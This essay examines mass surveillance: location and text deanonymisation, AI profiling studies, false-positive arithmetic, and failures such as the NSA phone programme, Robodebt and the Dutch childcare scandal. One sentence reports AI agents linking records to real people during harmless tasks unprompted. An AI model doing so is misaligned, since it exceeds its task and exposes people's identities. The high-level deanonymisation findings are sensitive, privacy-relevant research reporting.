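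Brokers' location records usually carry no name, but the movements they record can reveal whose phone it is. Suppose a broker sells a file on one million phones in a city, and an investigator wants to find a particular teacher's phone in it. Her public posts place her at her school on Monday morning, a swimming pool on Tuesday evening, a garage on Wednesday and a concert on Saturday. If each sighting matches one in 100 of the other phones not yet ruled out, about 10,000 will match the first sighting, 100 will match the first two, and one will match the first three. The chance that any other phone matches all four is about 1 in 100. The phone that does is almost certainly hers, and the investigator can read the rest of its record, including visits to a clinic and a union meeting that she never posted about.

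The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent, which is too simple, since teachers at the same school may well use the same pool. Even so, real movements are about as distinctive as the calculation suggests. In *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave positions only to the nearest antenna and times only to the hour, yet four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The Google records in *Chatrie* were much finer, averaging 720 points a day, accurate to about 20 metres.

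After singling out the record, the investigator still needed the teacher's posts to name its owner, because they connected her name to some places and times. De-anonymisation, or finding out whose record it is when it carries no name, therefore becomes easier as people publish more elsewhere, even if the record never changes. Often posts aren't necessary, because software can show where a phone is at night and during working hours, and few people share both a home and a workplace. A phone that its owner carries all day does much of what Clarke thought only a bodily feature could do.

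### Identifying people from what they write

Researchers had long known how to match structured data such as coordinates or film ratings. Ordinary writing was harder, because somebody had to read it and notice the clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web.

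The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67 per cent). When it offered a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time, and it usually gave no name when its confidence was low. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that the test was easier than most real cases, because people who link their accounts to their real names have little reason to hide who they are.

A second experiment tells us more about searching a large population. The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model extracted personal details from the posts, and software then used numerical summaries of those details to find the 100 most similar accounts. Other models picked the most likely account and rated their confidence in the match. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 per cent of the proposed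 matches were correct, the method found 45 per cent of the people's accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older technique for matching structured data.

A bigger crowd gives some protection, but less than one might expect. At 90 per cent precision, the share of people found fell from 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 27 per cent among 100 million, but that extrapolates to a pool roughly a thousand times larger, so it deserves caution. People who write more are also easier to find. When the same researchers matched film fans across Reddit communities, they found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

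The newer models are also better at identifying people from the older kind of data. In 2006 Netflix released film ratings without customers' names, and researchers showed that they could match some of the ratings to public reviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated this matching in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), using very few clues per person. AI agents identified 79 per cent of the people, compared with 56 per cent for the classical method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked a record to a person while doing a harmless task, without anyone asking them to.

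It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real, anonymised interviews about how people use AI at work, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. They then had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models named the right person in about 48 per cent of these.

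The two results are not directly comparable. Nobody outside the original project knows who the real interviewees were, so some correct guesses may have gone unverified, whereas Wen and Li based the artificial interviews on people chosen because they had pages online. The method probably works well on people with a public presence and much less well on everyone else. Blanking out names and places was a weak defence. Among a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still succeeded on 85 per cent after the blanking.

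### Inferring what people never stated

As well as a writer's name, language models can infer facts the writer never stated, and researchers knew this before they could reliably identify authors. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. One user complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

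The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took one 240th of the time. But the researchers had worked out the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles and sometimes searching the web, so the accuracy figures measure how well a model agrees with a careful human reader, who may also be wrong. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details.

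Later work has broadened the method more than it has raised the reported accuracy. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that links its conclusions to the posts they are based on. It inferred attributes correctly in 87 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 85 per cent on another, and cited supporting posts for more than 98 per cent of its conclusions. These citations let an honest analyst catch mistakes, but they could also make a wrong conclusion look well founded. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) extended the task to invented profiles that combined text and images, and found that models inferred 12 attributes faster and more accurately than human judges.

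These tests are probably easier for the models than real data would be. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that many such studies use clean, selected material that contains the sensitive information by design. Most real posts are about topics like football or the weather and reveal little about their authors.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, came closer to real conditions. They recruited 30 consenting computer scientists and gave a system called IcebergExplorer only each person's name and main employer. The system searched the web, used what it found to choose its next searches, and corrected earlier entries when new evidence contradicted them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person, 93 per cent of them correct. Human experts found 15 facts each, all of them correct, in about 18 minutes.

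Chen and colleagues claim more than 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. Only the GPT-4o version met both the speed and accuracy claims, and it refused to profile 30 per cent of the targets. The Gemini version took 21 minutes, and its 93 per cent accuracy still leaves about seven false facts in an average profile, which is a lot if an official treats the profile as true. The computer scientists they profiled were also easy subjects, since their publications, employers and collaborators are usually online.

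Together, the studies support the claim that AI can assemble scattered public information into detailed profiles at low cost, a worry Anthropic raised in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. They don't show that it can do this for everyone. But the experimenters could use only public material, while a government could add tax files, phone records and purchased location data, so its profiles of people who post nothing online could be much better than these tests suggest.

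### What complete records would still leave out

Suppose a government did obtain every record and join them all correctly. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could have the knowledge it would need to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. People on the spot know these facts, which change constantly. Hayek thought statistics could not convey them to a planner, because compiling statistics lumps together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices work better, because when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users save tin without having to know why.

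AI weakens part of this argument. A planner no longer has to reduce a million shipping messages to one figure, because a model can process them all and identify which ships have room. But some knowledge isn't in any record until someone has to make a choice. A shopkeeper may not know what she would pay for a second van until someone offers her one, so the figure won't be in her e-mails. People may also hide or distort what they know if a planner will use it to set their quotas.

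Hayek was writing about planning production, which takes far more knowledge than controlling people. An official who wants to stop a journalist from publishing may need to know only where she sleeps and who her sources are, and location records and messages supply that kind of fact. He doesn't need to know what a van is worth to a shopkeeper. Hayek's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a planner could be all-knowing, but much less reason to doubt that a secret police could be effective.

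In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined what states lose when they make society easy to read. He described how officials introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land maps so that they could tax and conscript people they had never met. Each tool recorded what the state needed and ignored the rest. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries similarly treated forests mainly as a supply of timber, and replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second often did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and varied soil life the trees depended on.

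Some of these simplifications were due to the limits of clerks and paper, and AI would ease those limits. A model can work with inconsistent spellings, local dialects and handwritten notes, so officials have less need to standardize records first. Other simplifications come from the decision itself. A tax office must settle on an amount, and a border guard must let someone through or turn them back, however detailed the file is.

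People also change their behavior in response to what the state measures. Scott describes a French tax that estimated the size of a house by counting its doors and windows. Peasants built or altered their houses to have fewer openings, which made the measure less accurate and the rooms darker and stuffier. Better AI might detect such workarounds sooner, but people could then find new ones.

Predicting a person's future from records is harder still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams unusually detailed data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better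 than predicting the average for every family. In the results, published in 2020, the best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

The sample was small by the standards of machine learning, the surveys were years apart, and they contained no private messages or daily movements, so the results don't establish that lives are unpredictable. Better models with such data would probably do better. But Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 40 of the families, concluded that researchers should expect poor predictions even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some of what matters never enters the data, and some of it happens after the data end. More surveillance can reduce the first problem, but it can't record in advance events such as a car crash or meeting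 an inspiring teacher that change a child's next six years.

Predictions over a few hours are much easier. Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010) analysed the phone records of 50,000 people and calculated that a perfect method could predict where someone would be in the next hour up to 93 per cent of the time, because most people keep to a few places and a regular timetable. That figure is a theoretical ceiling, and the records located people only to the nearest phone mast. Still, a police force with such records could make a good guess at where a known person will be tonight, though it would find it much harder to predict which 15-year-old will commit a crime at 25.

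## Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Suppose better data let a machine tell future attackers from everyone else with very few mistakes. If attackers were rare enough, most of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

This happens because the two groups differ so much in size. The machine may miss a plotter, or it may flag someone harmless, which is a false positive. Harmless people number in the hundreds of millions, so a mistake about even a tiny share of them produces a crowd that swamps the few real plotters. To know how seriously to take an alarm, an investigator needs the base rate (the share of people who are plotters before anyone runs a test), the detection rate (the share of plotters the machine flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of innocent people it flags). Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines them:

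share of flagged people who are plotters = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

In a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, one plotter per million people would mean 340 plotters. That rate is roughly Bostrom's guess for the minority whom no punishment deters. A machine with a detection rate of 99 per cent would flag 337 of them. If its false-positive rate were 0.1 per cent, it would also flag 340,000 innocent people, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be a plotter. The manufacturer could still truthfully call the machine 99.9 per cent accurate, because it would classify 99.9 per cent of the population correctly.

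| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 million | 10,100 | 0.01 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 340,000 | 1,010 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 101 | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | 1 | 50 per cent |

If the machine wrongly flags about one in 10,000 innocent people, it reaches Bostrom's ratio of a hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter. Bostrom also imagines governments jailing anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city, which is roughly the same threshold. Either policy could imprison about 34,000 innocent people in this country.

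How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. Bostrom mentions a milder policy that only bars people under weak suspicion from getting the materials they would need. Wrongly stopping a thousand people from buying a certain chemical does much less harm than wrongly imprisoning them.

### Testing every day

A permanent monitor would screen everybody repeatedly, not just once. Suppose it does so once a day, with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and errors that are independent from one day to the next. An innocent person's chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.9999 to the power of 365, or 96.4 per cent. The machine would flag the other 3.6 per cent, about 12 million people, at least once. If one investigator could clear one person per working day, clearing them all in a year would take about 55,000 investigators, more people than the FBI employs.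 The daily false-positive rate would have to be about one in 3.7 million to hold the yearly total to a hundred innocent people per plotter.

In practice, the machine's errors would be correlated. A chemistry teacher who buys odd supplies this month will probably buy them again next month, so the machine would flag many of the same people repeatedly. At the extreme, it would flag the same 34,000 people every day. An agency could investigate them once and then set the machine to ignore them, but the machine would also ignore any plotter the investigation had missed.

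The same system does much better when it looks for something more common. If one person in a thousand evades a certain tax, a system with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags about 337,000 evaders and 340,000 honest taxpayers, so about half of its alarms are correct. Mass surveillance is therefore least reliable at detecting very rare catastrophes, which are the best argument for using it.

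### What the telephone records found

Few governments publish how well their searches for terrorists work. One exception is a review of the National Security Agency (NSA) programme that began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, wrote the review, which the digital-rights group EFF (2014) filed as evidence in court.

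NSA analysts searched the database from one starting number at a time, rather than scanning all of it for suspicious patterns. A designated official first had to agree that there was reasonable suspicion linking the number to terrorism. The software returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. If every number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach more than 420,000 numbers. In 2012 the NSA used around 300 starting numbers, and the Board calculated in its report that the results would cover more than 120 million numbers. The true figure was probably lower, because people's contacts overlap.

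Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA passed about 2,900 phone numbers to the FBI and other agencies. According to a government filing quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump Part II* (2013), such tips helped open 27 full FBI investigations by the end of 2008. That is about one investigation for every hundred numbers, though the two counts cover slightly different periods and the FBI may have used some tips in other ways.

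The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The FBI might have found him anyway. New America, a think tank, examined 225 terrorism cases and also concluded that the records had no discernible effect on preventing attacks. It says the government justified the programme by citing the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver who gave $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab.

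These results do not directly test a machine that judges everyone, and the Board did not publish a false-positive rate. But the NSA had an easier task, because starting from a suspect's number greatly raises the base rate, and it still found almost nothing new. The Board did acknowledge that intelligence accumulates and that one tool is rarely decisive. In five cases, the records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators' time. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014), the Board's chairman, told Congress that two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis.

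The Board found no significant deliberate misuse, and nobody has published how many innocent people were investigated because of the programme. Correction took a long time: the public learned of the programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, and it continued until the 2015 law against bulk collection. According to Landau and Lubin (2020), the narrower replacement still gathered hundreds of millions of records from 40 court orders in each of 2016 and 2017. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had deleted three years of records because of "technical irregularities", and it later said it would not seek to renew the programme.

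### Robodebt

A bad test can produce many false alarms even when the offence is common. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, an automated system called Robodebt took people's earnings figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period under review, and compared the average with what they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person didn't supply further information, the system could raise a debt.

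Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would then treat her as having hidden A$13,000.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Federal Court judge Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had probably been overpaid, but averaging alone couldn't show which. A later public inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

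This failure came from the method rather than from a low base rate. The method was likely to misjudge almost anyone with irregular earnings, including many people who need benefits. A false-positive rate averaged over the whole population would have hidden this, because the method worked well enough for people with steady wages.

Centralisation spread the mistake because Robodebt applied one rule to everybody. A hundred local offices checking claims in their own ways would also have made mistakes, but different ones, and a puzzled official could have compared results with another office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department removed people from the process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year.

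The operators of a central system can correct everyone's case at once if they are willing to, and in 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued for almost three more years. Tribunals were meanwhile rejecting income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the system kept using it on other people. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, as the expected start of payments to people who chose an individual assessment.

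### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human review did not prevent a disastrous outcome at the Dutch tax authority. From 2013, the authority used a model to score the risk of childcare benefit applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

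The penalties made mistakes far more damaging. Parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. Besides parents flagged by the model, investigators also pursued whole childminding agencies and the parents who used them. The cabinet resigned after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities' conduct in December 2020.

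More than 69,000 people registered as possible victims, and officials finished their main assessments only at the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Officials recognised tens of thousands of them as victims, who received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average. The multi-year budget for repairing the damage is €11.3 billion, according to answers to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The progress report by Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible, covers separate help for children, former partners and surviving relatives. The cabinet hopes to finish paying compensation to all the parents by the end of 2027, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication service.

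### Plotters adapt

Terrorists try to evade detection, unlike most of the people under suspicion in the two benefit systems. A plotter can learn that certain purchases or searches attract attention and then pay cash, borrow a phone or send messages by hand. Innocent people mostly carry on as before, because they don't know what looks suspicious and have no reason to think about it.

When plotters take precautions, the machine detects fewer of them but flags just as many innocent people. If precautions cut the detection rate from 99 to 50 per cent, the machine finds 170 of the 340 plotters and still flags 340,000 innocent people, so the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter found roughly doubles to 2,000. The operators can make the machine more sensitive, but it will then flag more innocent people too. The plotters who escape detection are also likely to be the more careful ones,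 who may be the most dangerous.

Precautions also have drawbacks. Osama bin Laden avoided phones for years and relied on couriers, which slowed his communications and gave American intelligence a courier to follow. His large house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, which analysts already watching it found suspicious. That clue helped them judge one house, but flagging every home without a phone or internet connection would pick out a great many people who are old or poor.

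### Faces and images

Some deployed systems have very low error rates. London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a thirtieth of the one-in-10,000 rate that the imaginary country needed for a single round of testing.

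The cameras' task is easier, though, because they check only whether a face resembles a photograph already on a list. They therefore cannot find a plotter whom nobody suspects. The base rate was also far higher, at about one arrest for every 3,300 faces, partly because police chose where to put the cameras and whom to list.

Longer watchlists produce more false matches. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software in 2023, at one setting it falsely matched about one passer-by in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. Eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference precisely, but an average error rate can hide a higher rate for a particular group, as it would have with Robodebt.

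Scanning for child abuse images produces more doubtful results. Technology companies compare users' files with digital fingerprints of known images, and some also use AI to look for new ones. They send reports to an American clearing house, which forwards them to police abroad. In 2024 Germany's federal police had to sort through about 205,700 such reports, and judged that 48 per cent of them, almost 100,000, involved nothing criminal under German law. Not all of these were machine errors, since laws differ between countries and some reports start with a complaint from a user. The figure also doesn't measure the software's error rate per file scanned.

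The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took to show a doctor his toddler's infected groin. The software recognised what was in the pictures but not why he had taken them. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

### What better checks would have to achieve

One remedy is to run a second test on everyone the first one flags. If the second test also has a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it cuts the 340,000 innocent people to 340 while keeping 333 of the plotters. A third such test would leave less than one innocent person on average. Hospitals use the same logic when they follow a cheap screening test with a more precise one.

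A second test works only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A novelist who has researched bombs online may fail one test because of her searches and another because of the books she ordered for the same novel. If the second test clears only half of the 340,000 innocent people flagged by the first, 170,000 remain. It needs to clear 90 per cent of them to leave a hundred innocent people per plotter, and about 99.9 per cent to leave one. Tests that use different evidence, such as a visit to her home, have a better chance of doing this than a second model using the same records. When several agencies use the same model, their agreement may look like confirmation when they are all repeating the same mistake.

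Human reviewers can supply different evidence if they have time to look for it and the authority to overrule the machine, but they would also have to stay alert. A reviewer who checks 20 alarms a day would meet a plotter only about once every ten weeks. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for objects in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers of terrorism alarms did equally badly, they would clear about a hundred of the 337 plotters. Supervisors could plant invented cases to keep reviewers attentive, as airports do with baggage screeners.

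A language model that reads context could lower the false-positive rate. If it saw the father's message to the doctor, or the novelist's draft chapters, it could recognise an innocent explanation that older software would miss. To get down to a hundred innocent people flagged per plotter in a single round of testing, it would need to cut the rate tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This seems achievable, although daily testing would require a far larger reduction. Plotters could also fake an innocent explanation, for example by writing a few chapters of a thriller.

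Developers could check whether such a model met the target for false positives, because almost everyone is innocent and could serve as a test case. If it judged 30,000 innocent people without one false alarm, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. The detection rate is much harder to establish. To be equally confident that it exceeds 99 per cent, they would need about 300 real plotters, and the model would have to catch every one. If nobody has used a weapon yet, developers have no past attackers to test the model on. They could invent plots for it to find, but the results would mainly show how well it catches people who plan attacks the way testers imagine.

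## How the possibility of being watched changes behaviour

A machine that is bad at identifying plotters may still change how everyone else behaves, because people who think they could be watched may act differently even when nobody is looking. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a building around this idea.

### The tower and the cells

Bentham described the Panopticon in letters in 1787. He credited the idea to his brother Samuel, who needed to supervise a large workshop in Russia. In the prison version, the cells form a ring several storeys high around a central tower, where the inspector sits. Each cell has a window in its outer wall and a grating on the inner side, so daylight from behind makes the prisoner easy to see from the tower. At night, lamps on the tower shine into the cells. Walls between the cells keep the prisoners from seeing one another.

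Blinds cover the tower's windows, and partitions inside it block light that would show the inspector's outline. He can watch any cell, doze or go out, and the prisoners can't tell which. Bentham thought inspectors needed watching too, so he wanted the public to be free to walk in and look around. He tried for about two decades to get the British government to build his prison, but failed.

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault treated the Panopticon as a model of how schools, barracks, hospitals and factories produce orderly people. A prisoner who knows he is visible but can't check whether anyone is looking starts to police himself. The guard then rarely needs to use force, and it hardly matters who the guard is.

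A prisoner who cannot tell whether he is being watched might obey because he has weighed the risk of getting caught. Or he might have obeyed for so long that he has adopted the guard's standards as his own. If the guard left for good and the prisoners knew it, those who had been calculating would go back to their old ways, while those who had absorbed the rules would carry on obeying. Bentham's panopticon needs only the calculation to work, but in Foucault's reading prisoners also come to absorb the rules. Foucault relied heavily on plans, rulebooks and timetables, which are good evidence of what the designers wanted but poor evidence of how inmates reacted.

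### When obeying pays

A simple rule describes the calculating prisoner. He complies when

perceived chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a prisoner works ten hours a day and can earn 10 pence for each hour he secretly spends on private work. The inspector watches his cell for one of the ten hours, chosen at random, and penalises the prisoner if he catches him doing private work.

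| | Penalty of 60 pence | Penalty of 150 pence |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner can see when the inspector is looking | Breaks the rule for 9 hours | Breaks the rule for 9 hours |
| Prisoner can't see when the inspector is looking | Breaks the rule for all 10 hours | Never breaks the rule |

Hiding the inspector stops the prisoner from timing his offences, though the average chance of being seen stays at one in ten. If he can see the inspector, he behaves for the one watched hour and never pays a penalty, however large it is. If he can't, each hour of private work costs him a tenth of the penalty on average. With a penalty of 150 pence, that is 15 pence an hour, more than he earns, so he stops altogether. With a penalty of 60 pence, it is only 6 pence an hour, so he does private work all day and obeys less than he would under a visible inspector. In this example, the blinds help only if the penalty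 is above 100 pence.

Recording can raise the chance of detection. A camera covers all ten hours, but an inspector with a hundred prisoners would have 1,000 hours of video to watch each day and would miss most of it. Software that reviews everything removes this limit. If the camera captures 95 per cent of the private work and the software recognises 90 per cent of what the camera captures, the chance of detection is 85.5 per cent, and a penalty of 12 pence is enough. A government that catches nearly everyone can therefore get obedience with mild punishments. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence.

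False alarms weaken the threat, because people who obey can still be punished. If the software also penalised the prisoner in 30 per cent of the hours when he had done nothing wrong, obeying would cut his risk only from 85.5 to 30 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed 18 pence to deter him.

The same rule can explain a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because someone may observe them. Suppose a curious reader values an encyclopedia article about dirty bombs at 10 pence and thinks that a mistaken police investigation would be as bad for her as losing £5,000. She will not read the article if she believes that doing so carries more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of such an investigation. Someone planning an attack has much more to gain from the article and may not care about punishment. Fear of surveillance could therefore deter many harmless readers but very few plotters.

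### After the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about NSA surveillance. This helped researchers because the agency had been collecting data for years, so the main change that month was in what the public knew. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined whether people then read less about terrorism. The study covered 48 Wikipedia articles matching terrorism-related terms on a US Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all, then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks and measured the gap between them.

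Views fell by just under 25 per cent, excluding the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers in two of the months because of fighting in Gaza. With that article included, the fall was more than 30 per cent. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that the leaks could explain. The trend also changed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

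This long decline is less certain than the sudden drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's methods but notes that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could produce a falling trend even if surveillance deterred no one. However, a comparison group of articles about domestic security agencies showed no significant change in trend, which supports Penney's interpretation. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the drop look larger.

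*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries, using independent ratings of each term's sensitivity. According to Penney, it found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes a "small but definite change" in American searches, but calls it a wild exaggeration to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

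Some people may have changed search engines instead of giving up their searches. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, jumped in June 2013, according to research by Rosso and colleagues cited in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026).

### Experiments with reminders

The leaks reached everyone at once, so nobody can be sure what people would have done without them. Experiments avoid this problem by reminding randomly chosen participants of surveillance and comparing them with the rest.

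Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, a second read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read only the standard instructions. All three groups then answered sensitive questions about protests, Western sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine. In the third group, about 30 per cent chose "prefer not to answer". The surveillance reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points, mainly because of the question about protests, and had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours. The promise of privacy made no measurable difference.

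People who followed foreign media reacted most. The reminder raised their refusals by 6.1 points and everyone else's by 0.9 points. Karpa suggests that they had a better idea of which opinions were risky. They were still more willing than others to answer in general, so the reminder mostly quietened people who had been relatively outspoken.

This kind of silence can mislead a government. After the reminder, the share of people calling the invasion unjustified fell from 43 to 39 per cent, while the share calling it justified rose by less than one point. Support among those who gave an opinion therefore rose from 37 to 40 per cent, although a shift this small could be due to chance. Schneier on Security's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech* argues that state threats produce conforming speech as well as silence, but the reminder in Kazakhstan seems to have produced mainly silence.

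Festic and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023. Every three days, each person received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. At each of the 19 prompts, the notification and article had a 70 per cent chance of mentioning data collection. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the version that mentioned data collection covered women deleting period-tracking apps because prosecutors might use the data. Participants thought the study was about how people read news.

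When the material mentioned data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable fell by 13 per cent for searching for information on the topic and by 23 per cent for disclosing something personal. But people who happened to receive more of these reminders over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than those who received fewer, so the effect seems to be more a brief reaction than a lasting change.

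The participants already felt watched. Without a reminder, their sense of being watched online averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale, and the reminders raised it by less than 0.1. The experiment can't show how they would behave if they thought nobody was watching. In follow-up discussions, some participants said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university running it.

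Several other studies found little or no effect. According to Festic and colleagues' summary of earlier research, teaching 500 Austrian students about online privacy had no significant effect on their behaviour. After a German law against online hate speech took effect, millions of comments on Facebook pages showed hardly any sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people found that the national security law had no direct chilling effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear was associated with more careful privacy settings and more political activity.

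Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) reports a warning by Penney and the security researcher Bruce Schneier that mass surveillance with AI will "suffocate the very foundations of healthy democratic societies" unless governments make the right policy choices. The experiments don't establish that the effects are so severe. But they tested only a few sentences of text, and no participant knew a neighbour who had lost a job after a machine read their messages. A system that visibly punished people could have much larger effects.

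### What the Stasi left behind

East Germans had good reason to think the Stasi was watching them, and it could harm them seriously. Lichter and colleagues studied whether people from counties with more informers still differed from other East Germans after the Stasi was gone.

The Stasi may have sent more informers to counties that were already unusual, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. East Germany's central government made almost all policy, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory. Such neighbours could therefore have the same laws and similar economies but quite different numbers of informers. In their preferred estimates, the researchers used only the differences in informer numbers that they could predict from the other counties in each district. This reduced the risk that something peculiar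 to one county had attracted the informers.

On average, active informers made up 0.38 per cent of a county's population. Counties typically differed from that average by about 0.14 percentage points (one standard deviation), or 70 informers in a county of 50,000 people. The researchers then used a long-running household survey to follow people who had lived in these counties in 1989.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
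|---|---|
| Trust in strangers, in 2003 and 2008 | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
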